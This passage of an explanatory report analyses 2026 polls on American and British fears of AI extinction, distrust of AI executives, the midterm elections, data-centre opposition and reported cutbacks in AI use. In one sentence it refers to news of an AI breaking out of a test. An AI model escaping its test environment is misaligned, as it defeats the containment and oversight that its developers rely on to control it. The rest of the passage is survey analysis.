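- Worry about work was growing. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before.
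- Local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had become a national issue. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates of both parties backing away from such projects in August.

A warning and an incident can also reinforce each other. News of an AI breaking out of a test might have led people to take Hubinger's 10% more seriously, and Hubinger's warning might have kept them from seeing the hack as just a technical mishap. If so, the rise can't be divided into a part caused by each.

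A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would come closer to an answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has this design. Of the 1,320 Americans it surveyed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. The June and July round ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so another round with the same questions could show how many people became more worried and how many became less worried. Ordinary polls show only the net change. Respondents could also report which of the autumn's events they had heard about, though people who follow AI news differ in other ways from those who don't.

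### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Landymore introduced Politico's result as a sign that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders had told them, but Quinnipiac's poll suggests otherwise. Only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none.

In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the people who run the companies. Only 27% were unconcerned or gave no opinion, so even if all of them distrusted those leaders, at least 47% of Americans held both views.

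For these people, distrust may be a source of the fear. A powerful technology is more alarming when someone unreliable controls it, and Quinnipiac found that more Americans were worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. They may also treat an executive's warning as an admission. A person who doubts everything a tobacco company says in favour of cigarettes can still believe the company when it says that cigarettes cause cancer.

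The question was about trust in general, so it doesn't show whether Americans think the executives are sincere. Someone who suspects the warnings are marketing would answer "none at all", and so would someone who is sure Amodei is frightened but is appalled that he keeps building the technology. Coxon's criticism of his former employers was close to the second view.

### October and the elections

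Concern was still high in October. Politico found in mid-September that 37% of Americans saw at least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity, and the ABC poll found in October that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The gap is small and the questions were worded differently, so it is hard to tell whether concern was rising or falling.

The political gap looks wider in the later poll. In September, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters saw a risk that was significant or worse. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. Trump's "hoax" remark could explain the wider gap, but so could differences between the polls. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same people, and Republicans may be less willing to call AI risk "high". Trump also made the remark during Politico's fieldwork, so some of its respondents will already have heard it.

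People can remain concerned about AI without changing their priorities. In an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October, 35% of adults put AI among the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) lists it below the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Respondents in that survey could name many issues, so comparing the 35% with the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two for The Argument in May and June can't show whether AI had become a higher priority.

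In November, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. When voters in the exit poll picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), a report on a separate survey of voters in all 50 states, attributes the result to inflation, corruption and dislike of Trump. Neither account suggests that fear of extinction from AI decided many votes.

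The AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. It also found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but this probably reflects their overall opinion of him more than their views on AI, since a later AP-NORC survey found that 64% disapproved of his performance as a whole.

Data centres were the AI issue that most clearly affected politics. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked it when elected officials supported building them nearby, and 8% liked it. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked it and 14% liked it. Axios reported that the Democrat Sherrod Brown had spent millions on advertisements in Ohio calling a Republican senator "the face of data centers". In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

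Not all of this is action against extinction. People who object to data centres mention electricity prices and water supplies, and a person can hold those objections while thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes the buildings as a convenient proxy for larger arguments about the future, including anger at technology billionaires. Fear of AI itself may be part of that, although Talking Points Memo treats it as separate from opposition to data centres. A town can block a data centre by refusing a building permit, but voters who fear superintelligence have no comparable way to stop it.

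### Who stopped using AI

In Opinium's poll, almost one in four British adults said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it. This is the main evidence that the September warnings changed what people do. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the conversation was "cutting through" and affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

If a quarter of Britons had really cut back, that would be a much larger response than anything campaigners have achieved. The October 2025 open statement against superintelligence collected more than 100,000 signatures worldwide, which would be fewer than one US adult in 2,000 even if every signatory were American.

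The Opinium figure is probably too high. Most of those who reported a change had only cut down, which could mean asking one fewer question a week. People had just been reminded of a frightening story, and saying they had cut back was an easy way to express disapproval. Battiston and colleagues' petition had already shown that such answers can differ greatly from behaviour. Opinium's respondents were describing the recent past, which people report more accurately than their intentions, but nobody checked their answers against records of use.

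Longer trends also suggest that worry doesn't keep people away from AI for long. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 48% of American voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from June, while the share who were very or extremely worried about it had grown over two years. The ABC poll from October 2026 suggests how people can worry about AI and still use it. In that poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, so at least 8% thought it was bad for society but not for them. They can want the government to slow AI down and still keep using it, since giving up a chatbot would deprive them of something useful and do almost nothing to reduce the risk.
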